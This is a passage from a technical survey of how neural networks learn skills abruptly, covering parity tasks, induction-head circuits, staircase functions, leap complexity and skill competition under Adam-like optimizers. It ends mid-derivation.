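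They also trained a small transformer, with one block and four attention heads, at $\alpha=0.9$. Its emergence times grew as $k^{1.9}$, as predicted, so the fifth skill takes about 21 times as long to emerge as the first. This supports the role of frequency but is little evidence for the product of weights, because a model with a single weight per skill also takes a time proportional to $1/p_k$ to reach 5% and would have the same power law.

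The five skills at $\alpha=0.6$ differ in frequency by a factor of only 13. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, which covered a much wider range of frequencies, the time to learn a task grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$, so a task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn.

The data results agree better with the rule that each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn. Under that rule, the number of skills a network learns should grow as the dataset size to the power $1/(\alpha+1)$, so at $\alpha=0.4$ ten times as much data should give about five times as many skills. This held approximately, as long as the count included skills the network learned after its average test loss passed its minimum.

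Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained on 64 parity tasks with two relevant bits each. Each task's loss dropped sharply at its own time, and more frequent tasks were generally learned first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The solvable model would give exactly −1 if every skill started at the same strength, so unequal starting strengths could account for part of the difference. At $\alpha=0.6$, skills 63 and 64 differ in frequency by only 2.5%, so skill 64 could be learned first if it started slightly stronger.

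### Where networks depart from the curves

In the time test, the network's skills emerged when predicted but took longer than predicted to reach full strength. Nam and colleagues trace this to the several hidden units that share a skill, each of which follows an S-shaped curve at a different rate. In a worked example with three hidden units and a three-bit parity, two units levelled off at about the same time, and the third took about twice as long. The total strength is the sum of the three contributions, so it levels off more gradually than a single logistic curve.

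The discrepancy is reversed for data, where the network's strength stayed near zero for longer than the square-root formula predicts and then rose more abruptly. The straight line from the direct calculation would fit even worse, because it rises twice as steeply at the start. In the model, even a few examples of a rare skill contribute to learning it, because the other skills don't interfere. Nam and colleagues suggest that a network treats a few such examples as noise in the more common skills, but they did not test this.

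The results for model size varied a lot between runs. Nam and colleagues list ten runs with ten hidden units, where the model predicts a strength of 0.5 for skill 3. In eight, skill 3 reached a strength between 0.52 and 0.92. In another, the network skipped skill 3 and learned the rarer skill 4 to a strength of 0.78. In the last, it barely learned skill 2, although it learned skill 3 well. Networks therefore tend to learn the more common skills, but they do not follow the strict order that the model assumes. Michaud and colleagues also found noisier results when they varied network size than when they varied data, and suggested that the initial weights influence which skills a network learns.

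### Skills that compete for the same weights

Under plain SGD, the update is the sum of the skills' separate gradients, so a common skill does not directly slow down a rare one. An optimizer that rescales the step changes this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, and it began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common task.

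To explain this, they use a model in which each skill is a direction in weight space and its strength is the distance the weights have moved along it. They train it with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. As long as the common skill has the larger gradient, it determines the sign for nearly every weight, so the rare skill is learned only after the common skill's gradient has almost vanished. In this model, the rare skill takes at most about twice as long to learn as the common skill, however rare it is. Under SGD, its learning time grows as one over its frequency, and Adam falls between the two.

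Liu and colleagues therefore regard the $1/p_k$ rule as specific to SGD. Michaud and colleagues trained with Adam, which may be why their exponent was 0.81 rather than 1.

More generally, a plateau followed by a fast rise in a learning curve is not enough to infer a product of weights. Liu and colleagues' model has no such product, and its skill strengths are linear in the weights, yet its rare skill plateaus and then rises quickly. When a network is trained with a sign-based optimizer, a skill may be delayed only because other skills are learned first. Nam and colleagues' time tests avoid this problem because they used SGD.

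### What the product of weights explains

Replacing each product $a_kb_k$ with a single weight $w_k$ shows how much of the model depends on the product. With $w_k=0$ at the start, each skill follows the exponential curve of a single weight, $R_k(t)/S=1-e^{-p_kt}$, and the S-curves in time are gone. But Nam and colleagues show that the curves for data and size stay the same, because they depend on whether there are enough examples to determine a skill's coefficients, or enough units to represent it. (The power laws for the total loss, which a later section derives, also keep their exponents.)

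The model explains sudden gains in two separate ways. A skill emerges late in training because two small weights have to amplify each other. As data and model size grow, a rare skill emerges late because it needs a larger dataset to supply its 800 examples, and a larger network if more common skills take the first units. This second explanation doesn't require feedback between weights, but it is less complete because the numbers 800 and 4 come from a fit.

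The time explanation also leaves out finding the relevant bits, the hardest part of the task. The model's equations don't include the number of relevant bits or the number of skill bits, and the only product that affects the learning dynamics is $a_kb_k$, which always has two factors. The difficulty of finding the bits enters only through the fitted constants, so these should change for a task with, for example, four relevant bits among 100.

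The model then works surprisingly well. Nam and colleagues speculate that this is because networks also discover skills in stages, with weights that are useful for a common skill moving much faster than those useful for a rare one, so that the network learns one skill at a time and the skills hardly interact. The separation is clearest for the first few skills, which are the ones they tested. At $\alpha=0.6$, skills 100 and 101 differ in frequency by only 1.6%, so a network would have to discover them at nearly the same time.

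Ren and colleagues prove, for a different task, that a network can keep its skills nearly independent while it discovers them. Their target is a sum of functions that each depend on one hidden direction, which the network has to find. The direction of rank $p$ has a strength proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, and the network learns that direction suddenly, at a time proportional to $p^{\beta}$ up to logarithmic factors.

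In their network, a neuron stays very small until it nearly aligns with one of the hidden directions, so neurons that have not yet aligned barely affect the output. Once the network has learned a direction, that direction disappears from the remaining error and no longer attracts other neurons. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and far fewer hidden directions than input dimensions. It does not cover parity, but it shows that near-independence does not require ready-made skill functions.

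Both theories assume that the skills have nothing in common. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) drops this assumption by allowing several control bits to be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the corresponding relevant bits. Nam and colleagues' model would have to treat each combination as a new, unrelated skill, whereas a network might reuse the parities it had already learned.

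## Attention circuits whose parts depend on one another

In a transformer, the parts of a skill can be whole attention heads in different layers. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query at the current position with the key at an earlier position $j$ gives a score $s_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

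$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The head averages the values with these weights and adds the result to the vector at the current position, where later layers can use it.

Two such heads can work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a sequence contains A B and later A again, so that B is a good guess for what comes next. In an early layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the preceding token, A, and adds a copy of it to B's vector, which marks B as coming after A. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A compares its query with such marks at earlier positions, attends to B, and copies B to the output. The two heads together are called the induction circuit, which works for any A and B, including combinations that never occurred in training.

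Neither head alone helps with this prediction. Without the induction head, nothing at the second A reads the mark on B. If the previous-token head is missing instead, the second A can still match the first A, but copying from there produces A rather than B. In ordinary text the dependence is only partial. A previous-token head is useful even without an induction head, because the words A B together predict the next word better than B alone. Each head is also a product of matrices, like the four-matrix toy described earlier.

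### The transition in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first tied this circuit to a sudden change in training. They followed 34 transformers and measured how much each gained from a longer context by comparing its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. Induction heads formed during that rise. Models with a single attention layer never formed them and never gained much from context.

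The transition is visible as a bump in the total loss. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The change is not very abrupt on the measure used here, because the rise takes about as long as the wait before it (a ratio of about 1). It looks like a jump because the window covers only 1–2% of a large model's training run.

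To test whether the circuit causes the gain, Olsson and colleagues built its first half into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

$$\tilde k_j=\sigma\,k_j+(1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the mixing share $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The key at B then already contains the key of A, so one head can find B without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did learn to use context, and deeper models learned it earlier than usual.

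This is better evidence about training than removing heads from a finished model. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads, and found that almost all the in-context learning of small attention-only models came from induction heads. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation produced the ability.

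The smeared-key result does not identify the mechanism. Any theory in which a model has to learn two things predicts that it will finish sooner if it is given one of them. The theory of multiplicative tasks makes the stronger prediction that each missing part weakens the gradient of the others, and testing that requires equations or a more precise intervention.

### One softmax inside another

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, worked out such equations for a classification task. The network receives eight item-label pairs, followed by a target item from the same class as one of the eight items, and has to choose the target's label from 32 possible labels. When the classes are new and their labels random, the network can get the answer only from the context.

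Reddy used plain SGD to train a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a classifier. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the context, then jumped to nearly 100%. Attention to the previous token in the first layer and to the correct label in the second both appeared at the jump.

Replacing the two attention layers with just two adjustable numbers preserved the jump. For the analysis, Reddy simplified the classifier to one number as well. Call the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$:

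- $a$ sets how strongly a label attends to the item before it,
- $b$ sets how strongly the target attends to a label that carries a matching item,
- $c$ sets how strongly the classifier responds to the label it receives.

With $N$ pairs in the context, the first softmax gives the share $r$ of a label's attention that goes to its own item. This share then enters the score $y$ inside the second softmax, which gives the weight $w$ on the correct label and the weight $w_0$ on every other position:

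$$r=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N},\qquad y=b\,r,\qquad w=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad w_0=\frac{1}{e^{y}+2N}.$$

A third softmax, in the classifier, turns these weights into a probability for each of the $M$ labels. The loss is

$$L=\ln\!\Big(1+(N-1)\,e^{-c\,(w-w_0)}+(M-N)\,e^{-c\,w}\Big).$$

The middle term comes from the wrong labels in the context and the last term from the labels that are absent from it.

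The order of learning follows from where each number appears. At the start all three are zero. Raising $c$ already helps, because even evenly spread attention picks up the labels in the context and so rules out the absent ones. Changing $y$ has no effect while $c$ is zero, so the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $c$. Changing $r$ has no effect while $b$ is zero, so the gradient for $a$ is proportional to both. For $N=8$ and $M=32$, the early equations are

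$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx0.044,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}\approx0.006\,c,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}\approx0.005\,b\,c .$$

In a numerical solution of the full equations, $c$ rises above 1 at time 23, $b$ at about time 79 and $a$ at about time 90. By time 90, the loss has fallen only from 3.47 to about 3.2. Over the next eight time units it drops to about 1.0. A larger $a$ now raises $r$, which raises $y$, which enters an exponential. The resulting increase in attention to the correct label strengthens the gradients of all three numbers. Reddy describes the result as a cliff in the loss.

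The component $c$ can start learning without the others, so this is not quite a product in which one missing component removes every gradient. Reddy removed this head start by using exactly as many labels as there are pairs, so that every label appears in every context. With $M=N$, the last term of the loss vanishes, $w$ equals $w_0$ at the start, and all three gradients are zero. Only two of six runs then found the in-context solution, while the other four slowly settled into a poor one. Guessing among the labels in the context therefore helps the model learn the in-context solution, because it trains $c$, which gives the other components a gradient.

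### Three numbers out of nineteen

Reddy chose the form of this loss by hand. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive a similar one from the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer. Their model has $28D^2$ weights for vectors of dimension $D$, but they prove that training on a task like Reddy's moves the weights in only 19 directions. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged, so it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. Very few matrices are unchanged by such rotations, mainly multiples of the identity. The result requires that all weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible data.

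In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, the counterparts of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Training these three alone, with the other 16 held at zero, gave nearly the same curves and a slightly earlier drop, so the others were not helping the circuit to form.

Muşat and colleagues then solve for the loss exactly, using squared error, input vectors at right angles to one another, and a target that always refers to the last pair. For large $N$, and while attention to the correct label is still weak, their equations simplify to

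$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx\frac{1-c}{N},\qquad \frac{db}{dt}\approx\frac{c\,e^{a}}{2N^2},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}\approx\frac{b\,c\,e^{a}}{2N^2}.$$

The output strength $c$ approaches 1 within a time of order $N$. The model has then learned to output the average of everything in the context, and the loss sits on a plateau at $1-\frac{1}{2N}$. With $c=1$, dividing the last two equations gives $da/db=b$, so $a=b^2/2$. Putting this back into the equation for $b$ gives the length of the plateau:

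$$T\approx2N^2\int_0^\infty e^{-b^2/2}\,db=2N^2\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx2.5\,N^2 .$$

Muşat and colleagues prove the $N^2$ law and the order $c$, then $b$, then $a$. The factor 2.5 comes from the simplified equations.

For 100 pairs, $c$ reaches one half at about time 70, and the plateau ends at about time 25,000. When $a$ and $b$ both reach 2, about 95% of the plateau has passed, but less than 4% of a label's attention goes to its own item, and the loss has fallen only from 0.995 to 0.994.

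The equations also separate two sources of the abruptness. The first is that $a$ and $b$ depend on each other, so each grows slowly until the other has grown. The second is the exponential in the first softmax, which makes the growth faster than exponential and adds much of the sharpness at the end. If that softmax responded linearly to $a$, with $1+a$ in place of $e^a$, then $a$ and $b$ would still amplify each other, but only exponentially, as in a two-component task.

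*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a similar power in a related experiment, with a transformer on an associative recall task. In its fits, the length of the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79.

In language models, by contrast, longer contexts make induction heads form after fewer updates (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*). The number of updates was inversely proportional to context length to the power 0.62 times batch size to the power 0.37, regardless of model size, so doubling the context length cut it by about a third. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The artificial task scores only one prediction, so each extra pair is a distraction, whereas in text the model is scored at every position and a longer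 context contains more repeated pairs to learn from. The $N^2$ law therefore describes how the parts interact in the artificial task, but does not predict when a language model will form the circuit.

### Fixing one part throughout training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They used Adam to train a network with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, which the network had to label. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so memorising characters could not help.

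With five possible labels, random guessing is right 20% of the time. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in the context, which gave 50% accuracy and a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. It stayed on this plateau before its loss dropped to almost zero and its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into five computations:

1. a first-layer head attends to the previous position,
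2. it copies what it finds there,
3. the second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the vectors,
4. it matches the query to the key,
5. it copies the label to the output.

They then trained new networks in which some of these computations were perfect from the first step, a method they call clamping, and the networks had to learn the rest as usual. They fixed the activations rather than the weights because each network stores the copied information in its own directions. A first layer taken from a trained network was much less useful to a network with a different random initialization.

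The method follows from a toy model with three vectors whose product has to match a target. If all three learn together, the loss plateaus and then drops. Fixing one at its final value shortens the plateau, and fixing two leaves a smooth exponential curve, since the last vector now has a full gradient from the start. The transformer behaved in much the same way:

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
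|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous position | Everything else | Nearly unchanged |
| First layer's attention and copying | Matching and output copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop of about 75,000 iterations |
| Output copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
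| First layer and output copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| First layer and matching | Output copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three groups of computations drive the transition: the first layer, the matching, and the copying to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The evidence is most direct for matching and copying, because each was the only part left to learn in at least one run. No clamp leaves only the first layer to learn, so the evidence that it also learns smoothly comes from how the other curves change when it is fixed.

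The groups also respond to different features of the data. Adding character classes slowed matching but not copying, and adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network. A theory that treats the circuit as a single unit could predict the delays, but not that they arise in different parts.

The network formed several redundant induction heads, even though the parts within each circuit depended on one another. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy on its own, and when Singh and colleagues removed only that head, the others together did about as well. Training with a single second-layer head also succeeded, but the loss dropped later. The parts of one circuit thus combine roughly like factors in a product, while the contributions of separate circuits add up. Extra circuits speed up learning but don't remove the plateau.

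### Circuits that form in several phases

A task that rewards partial solutions can have several plateaus. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) changed Reddy's task so that copying was no longer enough. It used three tasks, each of which assigned labels to items differently. The context gave four item-label pairs from one task, and the network had to work out which task it was to label an item that was not among the four.

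Accuracy rose in three jumps, each with its own attention pattern. At first the network used only the target item and was right 30–40% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among three labels. Next, its first layer attended to the labels in the context, which raised accuracy to about 75%. Finally, the first layer joined each item with its label, as a previous-token head does, and the second layer used these pairs, which raised accuracy to 100%.

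In the middle phase, a partial solution already improves accuracy. When two tasks use $K$ items and $K$ labels, and no item has the same label in both, the target has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess. Accuracy is therefore 79% for $K=8$ but only 56% for $K=32$. Networks restricted to this attention pattern matched these predictions almost exactly. In the three-task experiments, networks with 128 or more items skipped the middle phase, as one would expect when it improves accuracy so little.

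Minegishi and colleagues also trained networks in which only one phase's attention pattern was available. Networks limited to the first or second phase's pattern stopped improving at that phase's plateau. A network given the final pattern from the start rose to 100% accuracy without stopping at a plateau. The final circuit can therefore form without the intermediate ones, which appear because they reduce the loss before the complete circuit can.

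With two or more heads per layer, the accuracy curve became smooth. One head kept the circuit that uses only the target, while another developed the final circuit. The second head's attention patterns still changed abruptly, so sudden changes can occur inside a network even when its accuracy curve is smooth.

### Cause or correlate

Measurements from an ordinary training run cannot show whether the parts slow each other's learning. Singh and colleagues demonstrate this with their own network. They took snapshots from normal training, made the matching perfect in each one, and measured the loss to see how well the network could copy by then. Copying still seemed to appear suddenly. But in the run with perfect matching from the first step, copying improved smoothly. Copying came late in normal training because it received a poor gradient until the matching improved. From the snapshots alone,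 one could have concluded that copying was inherently abrupt.

A graded version of the experiment supports this reading. Singh and colleagues fixed one head's attention at different strengths, from no preference for the correct label to attending only to that label. As the strength increased, the loss curve changed from the usual plateau and drop to a slow exponential and then to a fast one. If fixing the head's attention only reduced the amount left to learn, we would expect the curve to get shorter, but not necessarily to change shape. However, fixing the first layer also separates information that the network would normally have to disentangle, which makes the remaining task a little easier.

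Two other explanations for the plateau fit these results less well. The first, modeled by Liu and colleagues, is that skills compete under an optimizer that rescales steps. But Reddy and Minegishi and colleagues used plain SGD, which does not rescale steps, and Singh and colleagues used the same optimizer for their smooth clamped curves as for their abrupt ones. The second is that a burst of especially useful data sets off the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training examples that influenced them. These examples were spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores jumped. Influential examples from early or late in training worked just as well inside the transition window, and the heads kept developing when 95% of the examples in that window were masked. These findings are consistent with gradual progress in the weights, but they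 do not identify which weights depend on which.

The case that joint dependence causes the plateau is strong for small attention-only networks. For large language models, it rests mainly on the smeared-key experiment, which Olsson and colleagues rate as weak evidence at large scale. They also note that the transition might be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, which would help many circuits at once.

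Timing is a poor guide at that scale, because attention can change suddenly for other reasons. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed models with about a billion active parameters. In two of them, trained on the same data, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20–23 billion tokens. Later, heads in both models came to direct much of their attention to the first token of the text. This change was sharp in one model, with its halfway point at 264 billion tokens, and gradual in the other, with its halfway point at 419 billion.

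## Skills that are built from other skills

A network can learn a skill with many parts through several shorter plateaus instead of one long one. This can happen when learning some of the parts on their own lowers the training loss. The network can then learn those parts early, and at each later stage it has to learn only the missing parts together. The running products in the parity example had this effect, but someone had to add them to the data. A target function can also contain its own intermediate steps.

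### A staircase beside a bare product

Take two functions of the same three hidden bits, which a network has to predict under squared error:

$$h_{\text{product}}=x_1x_2x_3,\qquad h_{\text{staircase}}=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) open *The merged-staircase property* with this pair of functions. With $n$ input bits, any method that only fits output weights to fixed features needs on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the staircase from on the order of $n$ examples, but it can't learn the bare product from that few.

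The slopes for a single neuron show why. While its weights on the relevant bits are small and the network's output is still close to zero, they are roughly

$$\text{staircase:}\quad \frac{dw_1}{dt}\approx1,\quad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx w_1,\quad \frac{dw_3}{dt}\approx w_1w_2,$$

$$\text{product:}\quad \frac{dw_1}{dt}\approx w_2w_3,\quad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx w_1w_3,\quad \frac{dw_3}{dt}\approx w_1w_2,$$

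leaving out constants that depend on the activation function. In the staircase, the term $x_1$ gives the first weight a slope immediately. The term $x_1x_2$ then gives the second weight a slope in proportion to the first, and so on up. Starting from zero, the three weights grow as $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$. If the approximation held all the way, they would reach 1 at times 1, 1.4 and 1.7. In the bare product, weights that start at zero never move. A random start with $n=10{,}000$ makes each about 0.01, and the wait is then about 100, as in the three-component task earlier.

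An earlier experiment shows the same contrast with ten relevant bits out of 30. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network on the staircase that runs from $x_1$ up to the product of all ten bits, and its error fell almost to zero. The same network with the same settings made no progress on the ten-bit product alone. On the staircase, the shorter products appeared in the network's output before the longer ones.

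The terms need not form a single chain. Abbe and colleagues define a function as having the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that no earlier term contained. The function $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ qualifies because the four single-bit terms can come first, and the product then adds no new bit. They prove that a function must have this property for a very wide two-layer network to learn it in one pass over on the order of $n$ examples.

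It is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions are functions with special symmetries, such as $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$. This function stays the same if we swap bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4, so the weights on bits 1 and 2 stay equal throughout training, as do those on bits 3 and 4. The network therefore cannot distinguish $x_1x_3$ from $x_2x_3$. Giving the terms unequal coefficients generally breaks the symmetry.

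The function $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ lacks the property because its second term adds two bits at once. After the network has learned $x_1$, the weights on bits 2 and 3 can each grow only when the other is nonzero, as in the two-component task. The resulting delay is only logarithmic, but that still exceeds a strict limit of order $n$. In the infinite-size limit that the theorem uses, both weights start at exactly zero and stay there.

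### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to steps of any height. Write $S_1,S_2,\dots$ for the sets of bits in the function's terms. The leap of the function is

$$\text{Leap}=\min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \big|\,S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\,\big| .$$

In words, arrange the terms in the most favourable order, count the new bits that each term adds, and take the largest count. Their main conjecture is that SGD with fresh examples then needs about

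$$n^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\;1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. For eight relevant bits among 100, this gives:

| Target | New bits per term | Leap | Predicted steps | For $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1\cdots x_8$ | 1 each | 1 | $n$ | 100 |
| $x_1\cdots x_4+x_1\cdots x_8$ | 4, then 4 | 4 | $n^3$ | 1 million |
| $x_1\cdots x_8$ | 8 | 8 | $n^7$ | 100 trillion |

(Constants and logarithms are again left out, so only the comparison between rows means much.)

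Adding a single intermediate term halfway up makes the task about 100 million times faster to learn. The delay therefore depends on how many new parts a network has to find together, not on the total number of parts in the finished skill.

The leap also predicts the shape of the learning curve. Each term that adds new bits has its own plateau, whose length depends on how many bits it adds. In one experiment with $n=100$, Abbe and colleagues used a target with nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four stages as the network learned each product in turn. The theory predicts that the longest plateau lasts on the order of $n^4$ steps, whereas a product of 14 bits on its own would take on the order of $n^{13}$.

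The general conjecture is unproven. The existing proof covers only normally distributed inputs and a two-layer network that trains its first layer and then its second, with an extra operation that keeps the weights bounded. It also requires nested terms with leaps of at least 2. It is an open theoretical question whether learning still proceeds in stages when a large leap comes before a smaller one. A matching lower bound of order $n^{\text{Leap}}$ queries holds for random bits, but like the earlier bound for parity, it does not strictly cover SGD on single examples.

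Reusing examples can also beat these predictions when the inputs are normally distributed. Dandi and colleagues give a target for which single-pass training found only one hidden direction, while training on a repeated batch found more. For another target, neither method found more than the first direction. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) compares the two methods on a target in $d$ dimensions whose first direction is easy for both. Learning the second direction took on the order of $d$ steps with repeated data and $d^2$ steps without it.

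After finding the relevant inputs, a network must also learn how to combine them. On $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ with normally distributed inputs, a two-layer network in the 2023 experiments quickly put its weights on the three relevant inputs but then struggled to fit the terms. A five-layer network fitted them faster, though Abbe and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Parts that come as separate examples

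In a staircase function, every label is the sum of all the steps. Real training data are more likely to contain easy and hard problems as separate examples. *On the creation of narrow AI* studies this case with compositional multitask sparse parity, the variant of multitask sparse parity in which several control bits can be on at once.

The main experiment has 64 task bits and four basic tasks, each the parity of four bits that no other basic task uses. When all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 of these bits. A learner that sees only this combined task has about 490 trillion possible sets of bits to choose from, compared with 635,376 for each basic task.

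The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and trained with Adam. When the data contained the four basic tasks and the combination in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks learned the combination within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the combination, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. The successful networks typically saw far fewer examples of the combined task than the unsuccessful ones, so more practice on it can't explain the difference.

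Probably the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second computes the parity of those four results, so the network never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly. If so, depth should help, and it did. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combination, and those took much longer. A further comparison suggests that the deeper network's advantage does not come mainly from its extra weights.

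Even the shallow networks did far better with the basic tasks than without them, although they had no second hidden layer in which to combine finished parities. Leap complexity suggests that this is partly because the basic tasks show which 16 bits matter. Depth would then also let a network reuse the parities themselves.

The paper calls the task "fairly contrived" and says it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. In many domains, a narrow model trained only on data from that domain works well. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text first.

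### The Domino effect

When one skill builds on another, the second often starts to improve just as the first is finished. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect. They trained a small network on three parities of a 32-bit string,

$$y_1=x_1x_2,\qquad y_2=x_3x_4,\qquad y_3=x_1x_2x_3x_4,$$

all equally frequent. The third began to improve right after the network had mastered the first two.

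This order alone is weak evidence that the network reused $y_1$ and $y_2$, because a four-bit parity has a smaller initial gradient than a two-bit one and would be learned last anyway. A control experiment replaced $y_3$ with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but shares nothing with the other tasks. The network learned this version much later than the original, so it must have learned the original faster partly because of the two smaller parities.

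But the same pattern also appears between skills that have nothing to do with each other, such as the two unrelated parities described earlier, where the second was ten times rarer but took only about twice as long. Sign-based updates can produce this with just two weights. Suppose that the remaining errors on the two skills are

$$e_1=\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad e_2=\theta_1-\theta_2,\qquad L=\tfrac12e_1^2+\tfrac12(0.1)\,e_2^2 ,$$

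and that training starts at $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, so both errors are 1. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_1}=e_1+0.1\,e_2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_2}=e_1-0.1\,e_2 .$$

Sign descent moves each weight at speed 1 against the sign of its slope. At first both slopes are positive, because the common skill contributes more to each than the rare one does. The two weights fall together, which reduces their sum at speed 2 and leaves their difference unchanged. The common skill improves while the rare one makes no progress.

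At time 0.45, $e_1$ has dropped to 0.1, so the common skill is 90% learned, and the slope for $\theta_2$ reaches zero. From then on, $\theta_2$ zigzags back upwards while $\theta_1$ keeps falling, and the rare skill improves quickly. The rare skill is 90% learned at about time 0.95, which is about twice as long as the common skill took, and both errors reach zero at time 1. Making the rare skill a thousand times rarer would not delay the finish, because $\theta_1$ would still travel the same distance at the same speed. Under gradient flow, the common skill would be 90% learned at time 1.15 and the rare one at time 11.5.

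The two skills here compete because they use the same weights and the update keeps only one sign per weight. Neither is a prerequisite for the other. If each skill had its own weight, sign descent would finish both at the same time. Liu and colleagues show this with four quadratic terms whose coefficients are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each term had its own weight, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace. When they rotated the axes so that every weight affected every term, the terms fell one after another. Plain gradient descent gave the same curves in both cases.

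They summarise the competition in what they call the Resource model. With $u_i$ for the share of skill $i$ not yet learned and $p_i$ for its frequency,

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_jp_ju_j+N_0}.$$

Each skill gets a share of the update in proportion to its current gradient, and $N_0$ represents the part of the update lost to noise. If $N_0=0$, the shares add up to 1, so the network's total rate of progress is constant and two skills take exactly twice as long to learn as one. The equations also imply that $u_2=u_1^{\,p_2/p_1}$. When the common skill is 90% learned, a skill one-tenth as frequent is 21% learned, and a skill one-thousandth as frequent is only 0.2% learned. Skills are therefore learned strictly one after another only when their frequencies differ greatly. In simulations with power-law frequencies, Liu and colleagues saw this mainly for the first few skills when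 the power law was steep, while the other skills had smoother, overlapping learning curves.

Separating the weights should remove the competition in a real network too. Researchers tested this by training networks to output the squares of two numbers, one of which was zero in 99% of examples. Ordinary networks learned the common square before the rare one. Networks with a separate part for each number learned both in parallel.

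Dependence and competition can look the same in a learning curve, but removing the first skill from the training data should distinguish them. The network should then learn the second skill sooner if the two were competing for the update, and later or not at all if the second depended on the first. The 16-bit combination failed without the basic tasks, so by this test it depends on them. The networks were trained with Adam, so some competition may have added to the delay, but it cannot explain the failure.

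### Demand and conditional complexity

A theory of learning order has to include both how often a skill is useful and how much easier other skills make it to learn. Minniti and colleagues combine the two, treating a network as a collection of quanta that it reuses across examples and learns one at a time.

Their derivation begins with a gradient descent step. Suppose that the network still lacks a quantum $q$, and that a fraction $p_q$ of examples need it. They call this fraction the demand. Let $v_q$ be the direction in weight space that would build $q$. On the examples that need it, the downhill gradient has an average component $s_q$ along this direction. If the other examples contribute nothing on average, each step moves the weights by $\eta\,p_q\,s_q$ along $v_q$. If the network has to move a distance $d_q$ before $q$ works reliably, the time needed is

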